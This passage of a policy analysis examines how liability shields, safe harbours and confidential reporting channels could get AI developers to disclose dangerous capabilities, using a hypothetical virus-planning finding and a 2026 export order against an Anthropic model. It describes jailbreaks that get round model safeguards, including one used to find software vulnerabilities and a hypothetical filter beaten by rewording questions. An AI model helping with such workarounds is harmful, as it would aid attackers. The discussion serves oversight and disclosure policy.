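The usual template is the EPA's Audit Policy, which since 1995 has reduced penalties for companies that find and disclose their own violations. EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000) divides a civil penalty into two parts. One recovers what the company gained by breaking the law, and the other, the "gravity-based" part, punishes it. A company pays none of the gravity-based part if it meets nine conditions:

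1. It found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system.
2. It found the violation voluntarily, and not through monitoring that a law, permit or settlement required.
3. It told the EPA in writing within 21 days.
4. It came forward before an inspection, a complaint or a whistleblower exposed the problem.
5. It corrected the violation within 60 days, or gave notice that it needed longer, and remedied any harm.
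6. It agreed to take steps to prevent a recurrence.
7. It had not committed the same or a closely related violation at that site within three years, or as part of a pattern across its sites within five.
8. The violation caused no serious actual harm, could not have presented an "imminent and substantial endangerment", and broke no court order or settlement.
9. It cooperated with the agency.

A company that meets every condition except the first gets 75% off the penalty. The EPA may still collect what a company gained financially from the violation, so that violators don't undercut competitors that spent money on complying. The agency will generally not recommend criminal prosecution of a company that meets the last eight conditions, but the Justice Department makes the final decision, and guilty individuals can still face charges.

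From 1995 to 2020, over 10,000 entities used the policy to disclose violations at nearly 28,000 facilities, according to EPA (2021). More than half of the violations were reporting failures under a single statute, which requires facilities to tell officials about the hazardous chemicals they hold or release. The figures are therefore good evidence that companies will come forward when they can fix the violation by filing a missing form, but much weaker evidence that they would disclose a grave hazard.

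Over the same period, the EPA refused relief because of serious harm or endangerment "less than a dozen times", according to an EPA document quoted in EHS Daily Advisor. One case involved a release that forced a community to evacuate, and another involved an employee's death. The low number may mean that the EPA reads the exclusion narrowly, or that companies with the worst violations do not come forward.

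The policy also depends on the threat that government inspectors will find violations if companies don't. In a 1995 Price Waterhouse survey that the EPA cites, more than 90% of the companies that ran environmental audits said they did so partly to find violations before inspectors did. AI developers don't face this threat, because no inspector is likely to discover the virus finding.

The Audit Policy is an awkward precedent for immunity because the EPA says it "remains firmly opposed" to laws that grant immunity for disclosed violations or let companies keep their audits secret. The agency argues that immunity weakens its power to deter wrongdoing, and that secrecy hides evidence from the people a violation has harmed. The policy is guidance that the EPA can depart from in a particular case, and it gives companies no enforceable rights. It offers relief only from the government's own penalties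 and leaves victims free to sue.

### When there is no violation to correct

Several of the nine conditions make no sense for a dangerous capability, and one would defeat the purpose.

| Audit Policy rule | Problem with the virus finding | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The company discloses a violation | There is none | It discloses a capability above a defined threshold |
| Legally required monitoring doesn't count | The EU AI Act already requires some developers to test | Any test counts |
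| The company corrects the violation within 60 days | No legal standard tells it when the problem is solved | A repeat test shows that safeguards have removed most of the uplift before release |
| No repeat within three years | The next model will probably have the same capability | Repeat reports are welcome, but repeating a safeguard known to have failed is not |
| No possible imminent and substantial endangerment | The most dangerous findings would not qualify | Only harm that has already happened disqualifies |
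| The EPA waives the punitive part of its penalty | The government has no penalty to waive | A statute limits what claimants can recover |

The endangerment rule suits an environmental regulator, which doesn't want to forgive a company for nearly poisoning a town. But a safe harbour for AI capabilities is meant to encourage developers to report findings that serious, so it would have to cover them and make protection depend on how the developer responded.

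The EPA's rule on voluntariness needs only a small change. It applies to how the company discovered the violation, so a company can still qualify if the law required it to report what it found. Under that approach, unlike the Justice Department's, Congress could enact both Moran's duty to report and a safe harbour.

The last row is the hardest to adapt because an agency can promise not to seek its own penalties, but only a legislature can take away somebody else's right to sue. Injury claims mostly arise under state law, so a developer that sells its model nationwide would want Congress to do it.

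### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a federal safe harbour bill in the U.S. Senate on 12 June 2025. The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, known as the RISE Act, would make a developer that meets certain conditions immune from civil liability for its product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. If a doctor relied on a model for a drug dose and the dose killed the patient, the family could sue the doctor but not a developer that had met the conditions.

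In exchange, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before deployment and keep both up to date. The model card describes the training data, test methods, performance, limitations and safeguards. The model specification sets out the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including those that users can't see. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known failures and appropriate uses.

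The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and people could still bring state-law claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), published by her office, Senator Cynthia Lummis says that the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI". That is accurate, although the immunity would be broad within professional services.

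The bill would not help the developer with the virus finding. It defines an error mainly as output that is false, misleading or incomplete, but the virus plans are dangerous because they are good. The bill also requires the user to be a licensed professional serving a client, which would exclude a terrorist. Granting immunity in exchange for publishing information would suit a dangerous capability badly, because a detailed public account of what the model can do might reach attackers before health officials had prepared.

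One provision that would carry over well gives a developer 30 days to update its documents after it discovers a new and material way in which its product fails. A developer that misses the deadline loses immunity only where the delay causes harm after that date. A similar rule for capabilities would give a developer a continuing reason to report, without removing all its protection over a late update that harmed nobody.

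The U.S. Senate text shows that the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It was still there in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*. Like the House bills, it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends.

### What became of SB 813's liability defence

California came closer to offering developers protection from liability in return for disclosing dangerous capabilities. Under the March 2025 version of Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, the state Attorney General would have designated private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been an affirmative defence to claims for injury or property damage, so a developer could have defeated such a claim by proving that its model was certified at the time. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Multistakeholder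 regulatory organizations* (2025), lists an exception for intentional misconduct but none for recklessness.

Each certifier needed a plan for dealing with chemical, biological and other high-impact risks, and for making developers disclose the risks they detected. A developer seeking a certificate might therefore have had to disclose the virus result to the certifier, a private body. The certifier would have reported to the Attorney General and Legislature only once a year, which is too slow for a warning.

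The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself. Opponents included the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people. The California Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby, also opposed the bill despite its promise of immunity.

The defence shrank and then disappeared. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the official summary of each version, and LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) supplies the dates of the amendments:

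| Version | What certification or an audit would do for a developer in court |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeat the claim, unless it alleges intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Create a presumption of reasonable care, which the claimant can rebut |
| January 2026 | Amendments delete the presumption |
| Signed 9 September 2026 | Count as relevant evidence, but not settle the case |

The presumption was already much weaker than the defence. The claimant in a negligence case has to prove carelessness anyway, so the certificate would mainly have given the developer an initial advantage that good evidence could overcome.

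Under the final text, the fact that an audit met a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". That probably adds little, since courts commonly let a company show that it followed industry standards. An audit could also hurt a developer, because an auditor who had warned about the virus capability would be a strong witness against a company that ignored the warning. The rest of the Act gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating expert auditors, now called independent verification organisations, but does not require developers to hire one.

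SB 813 as signed is therefore not a precedent for immunity. If anything, its history counts against the idea, since the Assembly passed a version without the defence by 67 votes to 6.

### Outside testers

Independent researchers who look for dangerous capabilities may get into trouble for the testing itself. To find out whether a model will help with a virus, a researcher may have to trick it into ignoring its safeguards, which developers' terms of use often forbid. The company could close the researcher's account or sue for breach of contract. The researcher may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Supreme Court narrowed that law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), and someone who only breaks a chatbot's terms of use through an ordinary account probably commits no federal crime.

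In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers voluntarily make two promises to researchers who test in good faith and follow established rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. The legal promise is not to sue them, and the technical promise is not to suspend their accounts. To support the technical promise, a trusted outside body, such as a university, could vet researchers in advance, or those who lose access could have a fair appeals process. This promise matters because a company can close an account in seconds without going to court.

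The Justice Department had already partly addressed criminal liability. Since May 2022, its policy has been not to charge good-faith security research under the hacking law. The researcher must be testing for, investigating or correcting a security flaw, must try to avoid harm, and must use the results mainly to improve security or safety. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. It also fits capability testing imperfectly, because a model's knowledge of virology, unlike a way round the safeguards on it, doesn't look like a security flaw.

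HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with outside security researchers, published a framework for AI testing in January 2026. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, to take no legal action over it, to waive conflicting terms of use, and to support the researcher if a third party sues. The promise covers only systems the organisation owns or controls, and a developer that doesn't want outsiders testing for weapons capabilities can decline to adopt the framework.

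*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls on policymakers as well as developers to offer a safe harbour, which would also cover professional auditors. Auditors usually have far less money than the companies they examine, so one large lawsuit could ruin them. A developer whose share price fell after a critical audit might bring such a suit. The paper warns that auditors may therefore refuse to examine the riskiest systems, where an independent opinion would be most useful.

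The proposed safe harbour would protect testers from both lawsuits and account suspensions. It borrows from the rules that cybersecurity researchers follow when they report software flaws. A tester would have to work under disclosed rules of engagement, report findings responsibly, not take or misuse sensitive information, and not break other laws. A biologist who, without permission, grew a dangerous virus to check a model's instructions would not be protected. In a dispute, the tester would have to show that they had met the conditions.

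Brundage and colleagues insist that the safe harbour must not free both the developer and the auditor from liability for harm within the scope of an audit. The FRONTIER Act would meet that condition by leaving developers liable, but it would shield auditors far more broadly than they propose.

Protecting testers could reveal some dangerous capabilities without any concession to developers. An outside team that ran the virus trial on a released model could publish a warning or take the result to officials. That route is less useful before release, when testers depend on the developer for access and usually sign confidentiality agreements. A statute could let them tell the government despite these agreements, but developers might then give fewer testers access.

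### Designing a safe harbour for capabilities

The safe harbour in *Frontier AI Auditing* doesn't cover developers that report a hazard. The paper's only comments on liability shields for developers in general are that they need very careful limits, and that the case for them is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that even best practice could not plausibly have prevented. An attack using the virus model might fit that description if the developer had built good safeguards, but not if it had released the model without them.

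The most important choice is which liabilities to remove. A statute could bar all civil claims, cap compensation, or bar only punitive damages. Barring only punitive damages comes closest to the EPA's Audit Policy, under which the agency gives up the punitive part of what it could collect. It would also ensure that testing and reporting did not expose a company to extra punishment for what it knew, while still letting victims recover full compensation.

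A shield against punitive damages alone needs an unusual rule on recklessness. The RISE Act withdraws immunity from any reckless developer, but courts often award punitive damages because the developer was reckless, so a shield with the same exclusion would protect almost nobody who needed it. A statute could instead provide that a developer that met the conditions was not reckless in releasing the model with the capability it had reported. The developer would still lose protection for later reckless conduct, such as ignoring evidence that users were getting past the filter.

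A report should have to be complete to count as made in good faith. The developer would have to disclose its methods, its results and any weaknesses it knew of in its safeguards. A developer that concealed any of these would lose the protection, even if it reported on time.

The EPA allows 21 days to report, and Moran's bill allows seven. The start date matters as much as the length. The EPA's clock starts when any employee has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred, so executives can't delay it by declining to read the results. In the virus test, the clock would start when the graders returned their scores. Seven days seems workable if the developer can send the details later, as Moran's bill allows.

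The developer of an unreleased model should have to mitigate the danger before release rather than by a fixed date, because the release can be delayed. If the model is already public, the developer should have to restrict the dangerous function within days. To check whether the safeguards work, the developer could repeat the virus test with them switched on and see whether volunteers with the model still do much better than those with a search engine. This second trial would add to *M*, and would have to include skilled people trying to defeat the safeguards, since ordinary volunteers might give up at the first refusal.

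Someone also has to decide whether the developer met the conditions. Early versions of SB 813 had a certifier decide in advance, which would have given the company certainty but bound the court to a judgement that might look wrong by the time of the trial. Brundage and colleagues would settle disputes about testers after the fact. That would be less reassuring to a developer deciding whether to report, though clear conditions, such as a seven-day deadline, would reduce the uncertainty.

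### Two developers

Suppose Congress has passed a safe harbour along these lines, and the developer with the virus finding reports it to Commerce five days after the graders return their scores. The developer holds the model back, builds a filter and repeats the trial, and neither the volunteers nor a team of specialists gets much useful help. It then releases the model and monitors it. A year later, a user discovers a new way past the filter and makes the virus. The developer qualifies for the safe harbour, so victims' families can't obtain punitive damages. They can still seek compensation by arguing that the filter was carelessly built, and can use the records of both trials as evidence.

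A second developer with the same result also reports within five days and adds a filter. But the report omits that the company's own staff have already defeated the filter by rewording their questions. The company skips the repeat trial and releases the model, and a user makes the virus using the same rewording. This developer gets no protection, because it concealed a known weakness and did not fix the problem before release.

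To prove the concealment, the families would need to read what the second developer told Commerce, but subsection (d) of Moran's bill would stop them from obtaining the report. A law that combined use protection with a safe harbour would therefore need another exception, requiring a developer that claims the safe harbour to produce the report it relies on.

### Whether immunity buys reports at the price of care

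The main objection, stated in the Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 813, is that the risk of liability makes people take care, so someone who is immune has less reason to plan and act carefully. A safe harbour might therefore make models more dangerous, even as it brings officials more reports about the dangerous ones.

This could happen with the numbers from the opening example. Suppose a further safeguard would cost $30 million and halve the 1% chance of a $10 billion judgment. A fully liable developer would add the safeguard because it would cut expected damages by $50 million. If a safe harbour removed 60% of the damages, the developer would save only $20 million, which is less than the safeguard costs, and would have no financial reason to add it.

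How bad that is depends on what the 60% consisted of. If the whole $10 billion was compensation for real losses, the developer has skipped a precaution worth $50 million to the public. If $6 billion was punitive damages, the real losses were $4 billion, and the precaution would have prevented only $20 million in expected losses at a cost of $30 million. A shield against punitive damages alone therefore weakens the incentive to take care much less, provided the developer can pay the compensation, which it might not be able to do after a pandemic.

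The main reply to the objection is that a conditional safe harbour protects only developers who take care. If the law made the $30 million safeguard a condition of protection, the developer would add it to keep protection worth more than that. The safe harbour would also encourage care earlier, by rewarding the company for running the test.

That reply assumes that whoever writes the conditions knows which safeguards work. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving companies "something for nothing", such as a broad shield in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors. That risk already exists. *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a letter in which the state Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and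 short of standards. The groups were opposing an auditing bill, but the same shortage would make it hard to decide which developers deserved immunity.

A safe harbour matters most in doubtful cases, because a developer that reported promptly, built strong safeguards and retested them would already have a good defence to a negligence claim. The developers that gain most from broader protection are those whose safeguards a jury might reasonably have found inadequate. That is a reason to limit the safe harbour to punitive damages at first, and to leave compensation alone until regulators can say what adequate safeguards for such a model would be.

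## The case for voluntary, confidential reporting

Some people who want governments to hear about dangerous capabilities would start with voluntary reporting rather than liability or legal duties. They argue that early findings are uncertain and sensitive, so a developer should share them in confidence with people who can build defences, without a regulator's deadline. The virus finding is uncertain because nobody has tried the plans in a laboratory, and sensitive because the details could help an attacker. A government biologist who knows where amateurs usually go wrong could help the developer interpret the result.

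A deadline wouldn't rule out that conversation, but a developer facing daily penalties would probably have its lawyers write to the government before its scientists called anyone.

### Finders, a coordinator and defenders

One detailed plan for such a channel comes from O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. They loosely follow a practice from software security, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer privately and gives it time to issue a fix before publishing. "Dual-use" here refers to abilities that pose a serious risk to security or public health, though some also have defensive uses. The plan works as follows:

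1. A finder, such as a developer or an independent researcher, obtains evidence of a dual-use capability.
2. The finder reports it to a coordinator, an office that Congress would designate within the federal government.
3. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the noteworthy ones to "defender" agencies, which sit in working groups with a designated lead.
4. The defenders analyse the capability and respond, ideally well before the public learns of it.

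With the virus finding, a health agency could alert DNA suppliers while the developer worked on safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues also give a role to cloud companies, which can tighten security and keep records of who is using their computers. In one of their examples, an open-source biological design tool improves until it gives a meaningful boost to pathogen design. Nobody can recall an open-source tool, but a series of reports would let governments follow its progress and gradually develop countermeasures.

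The comparison with software is limited because a manufacturer can usually patch its own program, but a developer that fixes its model doesn't prevent another company's model from having the same dangerous capability. This is a reason to tell defenders about the capability even when the developer has its own model under control.

The plan also relies on mandatory reporting. When it was published, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety-test results. O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to strengthen such requirements and to make reporting easier for people outside government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the requirements they had hoped to build on.

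Many of the experts interviewed independently complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Vague definitions can lead companies to over-report because they fear liability for not reporting, or to under-report because they fear that legal protections won't cover a report. A voluntary channel removes the fear of liability for not reporting, but companies still have reason to fear that their reports won't be protected.

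### Deciding who sees what

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) focuses on who should receive which information. The group that wrote it included Google DeepMind staff, academics and policy researchers.

| Information | Examples | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Current and planned training runs, training methods, expected uses | Government only |
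| Risks and harms | Safety-test results, incidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities | Government, participating developers and independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards, monitoring, customer screening, and cases where these failed | Government, participating developers and independent experts |

The virus finding belongs in the second row, so rival developers would hear of it. The developer that reported it would hear of their findings too, because only developers that contribute information may receive it. This gives a developer a reason to report that doesn't depend on any offence or lawsuit. A developer benefits from reporting if the other developers' warnings are worth more to it than *C*, the cost of reporting. But a developer could exploit the rule by contributing routine test results, collecting everyone else's findings and keeping its most alarming one to itself.

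Government recipients would need to be able to keep the information secure, understand it and act on it, and be independent enough to do so impartially. The outside experts would need specialist knowledge, strong information security and a habit of looking for ways a system could fail. A biosecurity agency could receive the virus report, while a cybersecurity agency could receive reports about hacking. Kolt and colleagues concede that governments would need significant time and talent to develop these abilities.

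### The channels that exist now

The United States has adopted parts of these designs but has no standing coordinator that covers all dangerous capabilities. The closest is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it access to models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The center had completed more than 40 assessments by then.

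Developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and specialists from across government can join the tests, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. So CAISI might discover the virus capability even if the developer didn't mention its own trial. But the agreements are voluntary, and Congress had not given the center permanent legal standing when the companies signed them.

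Britain's AI Security Institute also needs developers' agreement to test models before release, as it has no statutory power to demand access to them. Anthropic had both institutes test Fable 5, the model at the centre of the June dispute described below, before launching it.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). A classified benchmark determines which models qualify. The order also creates a clearinghouse at the Treasury to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The clearinghouse resembles the coordinator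 in the 2024 plan but covers only cybersecurity, so it would have no obvious use for a report about a biological virus.

The administration finalised the testing framework in August, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so a company outside the discussions could not easily tell what the government would do with its model.

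Developers have also made their own promises to inform governments, some firmer than others. In the February 2025 version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind said it would "aim to" share information with governments if a model reached a critical capability level that posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic made a firmer commitment to notify a US government body if a model required more than the company's baseline protections. Neither company set a deadline. The wording matters more now that California's SB 53 makes a large developer's framework commitments enforceable, because a prosecutor could prove far more easily that a developer didn't notify the government than that it didn't aim to.

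In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards) and significant patterns of misuse. It also promises expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security. Anthropic decides what is significant and what counts as a material advance. The early access comes before a broad release, so the promise may not cover a model that Anthropic shelves.

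H.R. 9333, a bill in Congress, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to run a voluntary programme for reporting and tracking AI flaws, in consultation with the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. According to House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, the programme would include common definitions and a national database covering "vulnerabilities, failures, and other flaws". A weak filter fits that description, but it is less clear that the virus capability does, because a model that answers biology questions well is working as intended. NIST could settle this in its definitions. Like Moran's bill, H.R. 9333 will lapse unless the current Congress passes it.

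### Sharing findings with competitors

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. A developer could use this channel to warn a rival that is about to train a similar model. A confidential report to the US government might not reach that rival. Because the exchange is private, outsiders can't easily tell how often members share a serious finding.

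Sharing information with competitors can raise suspicion under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing the virus result would probably be lawful, because a technical warning is of little use for fixing prices. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The 2015 law on sharing such information contains an express antitrust exemption, but the exemption doesn't cover biological findings. Lawyers had also taken some reassurance from the two agencies' general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, but the agencies withdrew them in December 2024.

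The legal risk is much greater if the developers then agree on a response. If five of them read the virus report and promise one another not to release a comparable model for six months, they have agreed to withhold products from the market, and concern for safety may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned competitive bidding because, it said, low bids would lead to dangerous construction. The Supreme Court held that the body could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was unsafe.

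Each developer may still decide independently to wait, but it should avoid discussing release dates with the others. The division proposed by Kolt and colleagues helps keep these decisions independent because training plans go only to the government. A federal coordinator could also pass on the warning without bringing competitors together. If developers need to agree on a delay, Congress would have to authorise it.

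### What officials may do with a report

A developer that reports voluntarily can expect some confidentiality but little other protection. The federal public-records law exempts confidential commercial information, so a journalist probably couldn't obtain the virus report. No general rule stops the government from acting on the report.

A 2002 statute gives more protection to reports about the security of critical infrastructure. If a company submits such information to the Department of Homeland Security in good faith and marks it properly, agencies and private claimants may not use it directly in civil cases. A finding that a model can disable power stations might qualify, but the virus finding probably wouldn't.

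Both 2024 designs assume that the government will act on what it learns. Developers worry that officials will react to an uncertain finding before they understand it, and in June 2026 Anthropic accused the government of doing roughly that.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, and released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking requests. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either version. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both versions for everyone.

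Officials already knew what the model could do. Before launch, the US government, the British institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic attack Fable's safeguards, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

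The new information was a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way round Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, relies on two sources familiar with Amazon for what happened next. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on 11 June during a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day, adding that other companies' models worried him too.

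Politico's source said instead that Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*. Amazon has declined to discuss the details. In either version, the warning that led to the order did not come from Anthropic.

The next day officials asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. The Tribune's *US Govt's export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix* reports that David Sacks, co-chair of the President's science advisory council, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* quotes a White House official who called the controls "a last resort" after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign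 of a national security concern and then set a 90-minute deadline. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

Lutnick's letter didn't accuse Anthropic of an offence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds: a power to impose interim controls on technologies essential to national security, and a power to require licences where the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence is unacceptable. Treating access to a model as an export was new, and its legal basis was doubtful. Export-control specialists told Reuters that the regulations do not control remote access.

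The seriousness of the jailbreak is also disputed. Amazon's researchers had used it to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Sacks said that the government and the partner that reported the jailbreak considered it serious. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group of having used the method, but the evidence for this was unclear. Anthropic said officials had never raised this suspicion. The public technical evidence, most of which comes from Anthropic, mostly supports the company's position.

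Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that it said blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often. According to LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026), which cites Reuters, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments.

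### Whether the order discourages reporting

After this episode, a company considering whether to disclose an uncertain finding knows that officials may give it 90 minutes to withdraw a product and keep the product restricted for more than two weeks. The episode doesn't show that a developer suffered for its own candour, because Anthropic did not make the report that led to the order. A safe harbour from damages would not remove the risk of such an order. Use protection would not remove it either, because subsection (d) of Moran's bill lets federal agencies use a report to prevent harm.

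The order may also discourage people from reporting jailbreaks. Amazon's warning led to the shutdown of a product made by a company it had invested heavily in. The next investor or customer to find a jailbreak might tell only the developer.

The same events also give developers a reason to report a capability before others do. Once Amazon had the jailbreak, Anthropic could not control whether officials heard about it. If Anthropic had promptly sent CAISI the technique and a comparison with other models, officials might have received a technical assessment before or alongside Jassy's call. That might not have changed their decision, but it would have given them better evidence. This reason is much weaker for an unreleased model like the one in the virus trial, because few outsiders could discover and report the capability.

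Cooperation continued after the order. Anthropic promised more reporting, and another developer gave the government a preview of its next models and limited their first release at the government's request. But much of this cooperation was no longer very voluntary, since Commerce could restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its promises.

Trust is harder to judge because the administration was already in conflict with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Earlier in 2026, CAISI had lost a director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that his ties to the company had concerned White House officials. A developer could reasonably doubt that the government met the standard of independence that Kolt and colleagues set for recipients,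 though none of this proves that politics drove the June order.

Better procedures could reduce that doubt. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many offensive tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could obtain the technique. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score low on added capability. With a shared scale, officials and developers could debate a finding before anyone issued an order. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a transparent and fair process.

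### The developer that does not volunteer

Voluntary reporting works least well with the developers that most need oversight. They may never run the virus trial, which leaves them with no result to disclose, and if they run it but ignore the result, they are unlikely to tell the government about it.

Supporters can reply that the government doesn't depend only on the developer's honesty. CAISI runs its own tests, and five leading American developers have agreed to take part. Researchers, customers and cloud providers can report dangers in other companies' models, as Amazon did. Under the reciprocity rule, an uncooperative developer would also lose access to its rivals' warnings.

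These checks work best on models that outsiders can use. They are much weaker when a developer keeps a model to itself or declines to give CAISI access. They may also miss foreign developers, though an American reporting duty would be hard to enforce against a company with no business in the United States.

O'Brien and colleagues combine a reporting duty with a voluntary route, so that reporting does not depend on goodwill alone. Under a similar arrangement, the developer would have to report the virus result because it comes from a controlled trial and shows a large effect. If instead a single tester had noticed that the model seemed unusually good at virology, the developer could tell government specialists in confidence and decide with their help whether to run the trial.

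## The case against immunity

Opponents of immunity want officials to learn about the virus finding, but they think governments can get that information without giving up the legal claims of people the model might later hurt. In their view, a developer that knows its model is dangerous and releases it anyway should pay for the harm. California legislators endorsed part of this view in the findings of the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025), writing that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks.

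Lawsuits can also reveal information. The EPA learned what DuPont knew about PFOA from a lawyer who was suing the company, so a law that barred the suit might have kept that knowledge hidden for longer.

### How immunity affects the decision to release

A developer that thinks only about money will compare the cost of a fix with the damages it expects to avoid. Let *B* be the cost of the fix and *r* the amount by which it reduces the chance of losing a lawsuit. With *D* again standing for the damages and *s* for the share that immunity removes, the fix pays when

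*(1 − s)rD > B*.

Suppose a better filter for the virus-planning model would delay its release and cost the developer $80 million. The filter would cut the chance of a disaster from 2% to 0.5%, and a disaster would cost the developer $8 billion in damages. Without immunity, the filter saves the developer an expected $120 million (1.5% of $8 billion), so the developer builds it. With full immunity, the filter saves nothing, so the developer releases the model at once without it. Partial immunity has the same effect if it removes more than a third of the damages, because the filter then saves less than $80 million.

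Even if a safe harbour protected only developers that used the filter, a developer that met its conditions could stop looking for better safeguards. Full liability would give the developer a reason to keep looking.

### When liability discourages testing

But if a developer hasn't yet run the virus trial and its liability depends on what it knew, running the trial can increase what it expects to pay.

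Suppose the trial costs $2 million and has a 10% chance of showing the model is dangerous. If it does, the developer will spend $80 million on the filter and still face a 0.5% chance of an $8 billion judgment, an expected cost of $40 million. The expected cost of testing is therefore $2 million plus 10% of $120 million, or $14 million.

If the developer releases the model untested, there is a 10% chance that it carries the 2% risk of disaster. If victims would always win against a company that had known of the danger, but only three times in four against one that hadn't, the expected damages are $12 million. Not testing is $2 million cheaper, even though testing would cut the chance of a disaster by three quarters.

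| Rule | Expected cost of testing, and adding the filter if needed | Expected cost of releasing untested | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims are less likely to win if the developer did not know | $14 million | $12 million | Releasing untested |
| The same, with full immunity for a developer that tests, reports and adds the filter | $10 million | $12 million | Testing |
| Victims always win, whatever the developer knew | $14 million | $16 million | Testing |

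In this example a conditional immunity makes the public safer, whereas it made the public less safe when the developer already knew about the danger. This advantage would disappear if reporting a dangerous result cost the developer more than $20 million, for instance by delaying the release further, because not testing would again be cheaper. Making liability independent of knowledge also leads the developer to test, and victims keep their claims.

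### Making ignorance expensive

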